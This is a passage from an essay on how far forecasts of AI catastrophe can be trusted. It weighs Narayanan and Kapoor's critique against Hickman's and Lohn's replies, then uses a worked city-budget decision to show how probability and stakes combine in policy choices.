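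Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls something impossible that then happens, which might lead unsure forecasters to guess high. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but correcting the estimates would require measuring how far off they are, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument implies that nobody can do that. They leave out reasons forecasters might guess too low because, they say, people use the high estimates to justify restrictions.

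Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Her best point is that critics make forecasts too. Calling a risk "negligible", she points out, is a forecast without a number, and different readers will take it to mean different things. The same goes for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would *increase* the risk, and she asks by how much. Her main example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users gave it a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This example is less relevant, because invasions have happened many times before and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

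An error in another of her examples shows why numbers are useful. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, gives a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1 percent chance, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the total this person started with. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead of using numbers.

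On forecasts of AI itself, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hickman asks who keeps being surprised by the pace of progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a forecaster's skill at predicting past AI milestones is evidence of how well they will predict the next one. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the milestones mean much. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and the two agreed with that figure because the question defined parity by exams in maths, physics and computer science.

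### Keeping ignorance separate

An unreliable witness against a defendant doesn't make him innocent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses Cluedo characters to show why a single probability can hide this. Mrs Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt with a strength of 80 percent. The other 20 percent is the chance that her testimony is worthless, which would leave the jury with no evidence of either guilt or innocence.

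Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore splits an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who claims to have no ignorance and gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe has the split 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If an analyst thinks the expert is only 30 percent reliable, the first two shrink and ignorance takes up the rest:

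0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,  0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24,  1 − 0.3 = 0.70

The evidence for catastrophe has dropped from 20 percent to 6, but the plausibility of catastrophe, Lohn's term for the share that isn't evidence against it, has risen from 20 percent to 76. It rose because discrediting the expert also discredited the expert's 80 percent estimate that no catastrophe would occur.

Lohn wants policymakers who hear a probability to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. These are good questions for the treasurer, but they won't tell her how much to spend. Given figures of 6 and 76 percent, she would still have to choose a number between them to act on, and her rough figure of 2 percent a year would help her more with that than the expert did.

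### Acting without a trusted forecast

A jury can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty, because the prosecution has to prove its case. Narayanan and Kapoor put a similar burden on anyone who wants the state to restrict AI, because the harms of a restriction are certain and fall unevenly, for instance on companies that rely on openly released models. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify themselves to the public, but using it to decide what to believe would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy. Courts may also be the wrong comparison, since a wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrongful acquittal, while with extinction, doing too little could be far worse than doing too much.

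The treasurer's decision shows how belief and stakes combine. She can do nothing, retrain all the city's clerks now, or run a small college that expands if layoffs begin. Her estimates of the cost, in millions of dollars, are:

| | AI takes over the work within ten years | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Retrain everyone now | 30 | 30 |
| Small college that can expand | 45 | 5 |

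At the consultants' probability of 8 percent, doing nothing costs 8 on average and the college costs 8.2, so she would do nothing. At 18 percent, doing nothing costs 18 and the college about 12, so debunking the report makes the college worth building. The college is the cheapest choice for every probability between about 8 and 62 percent, so council members who think the consultants were scaremongering and those who think they were complacent can mostly vote for the same plan.

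The college works only if the layoffs give some warning. If AI took over the work so suddenly that the college had no time to expand, and its cost in that column was 90 instead of 45, it would not be the cheapest option at any probability. The treasurer would have to choose between doing nothing and retraining everyone, and the right choice would depend on whether the probability was above or below 30 percent. So people who expect sudden change can't avoid arguing about the probability as easily as people who expect gradual change.

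The loss from extinction would be so large that it can outweigh a low probability. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development, and they compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. But a policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk. If a ban might lower the risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth, larger stakes make the choice more important without showing which option is better. One reader commenting on their essay added that nobody can say what the risk would be without any precautions, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Another asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restrictions would backfire if forecasts in this area are worthless. They wanted policies that do some good even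 if the risk is negligible, and this reader asked that the policies also do some good if it is high.

Their later work makes it clearer which policies they have in mind. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it counts as "normal" despite their huge effects. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, announced a research organisation based on similar views. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They want many kinds of defence, including but not limited to aligning the AI, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. They also accept that slowing things down "can buy valuable time", though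 they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

Resilience resembles the treasurer's college. Faster repair of software flaws or better hospitals would be useful whether a dangerous AI arrives in 2028, in 2050 or never. But the preference for resilience depends on a forecast that institutions will slow AI's effects enough for people to respond, and this forecast has no more of a scored track record than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor rejected. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test part of what it depends on. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and intend to keep checking whether AI agents can do open-ended research, as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict this, because it concerned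 well-specified tasks. But if reviewers start accepting the papers, people may have much less time to build up defences than a plan based on slow-moving institutions assumes.
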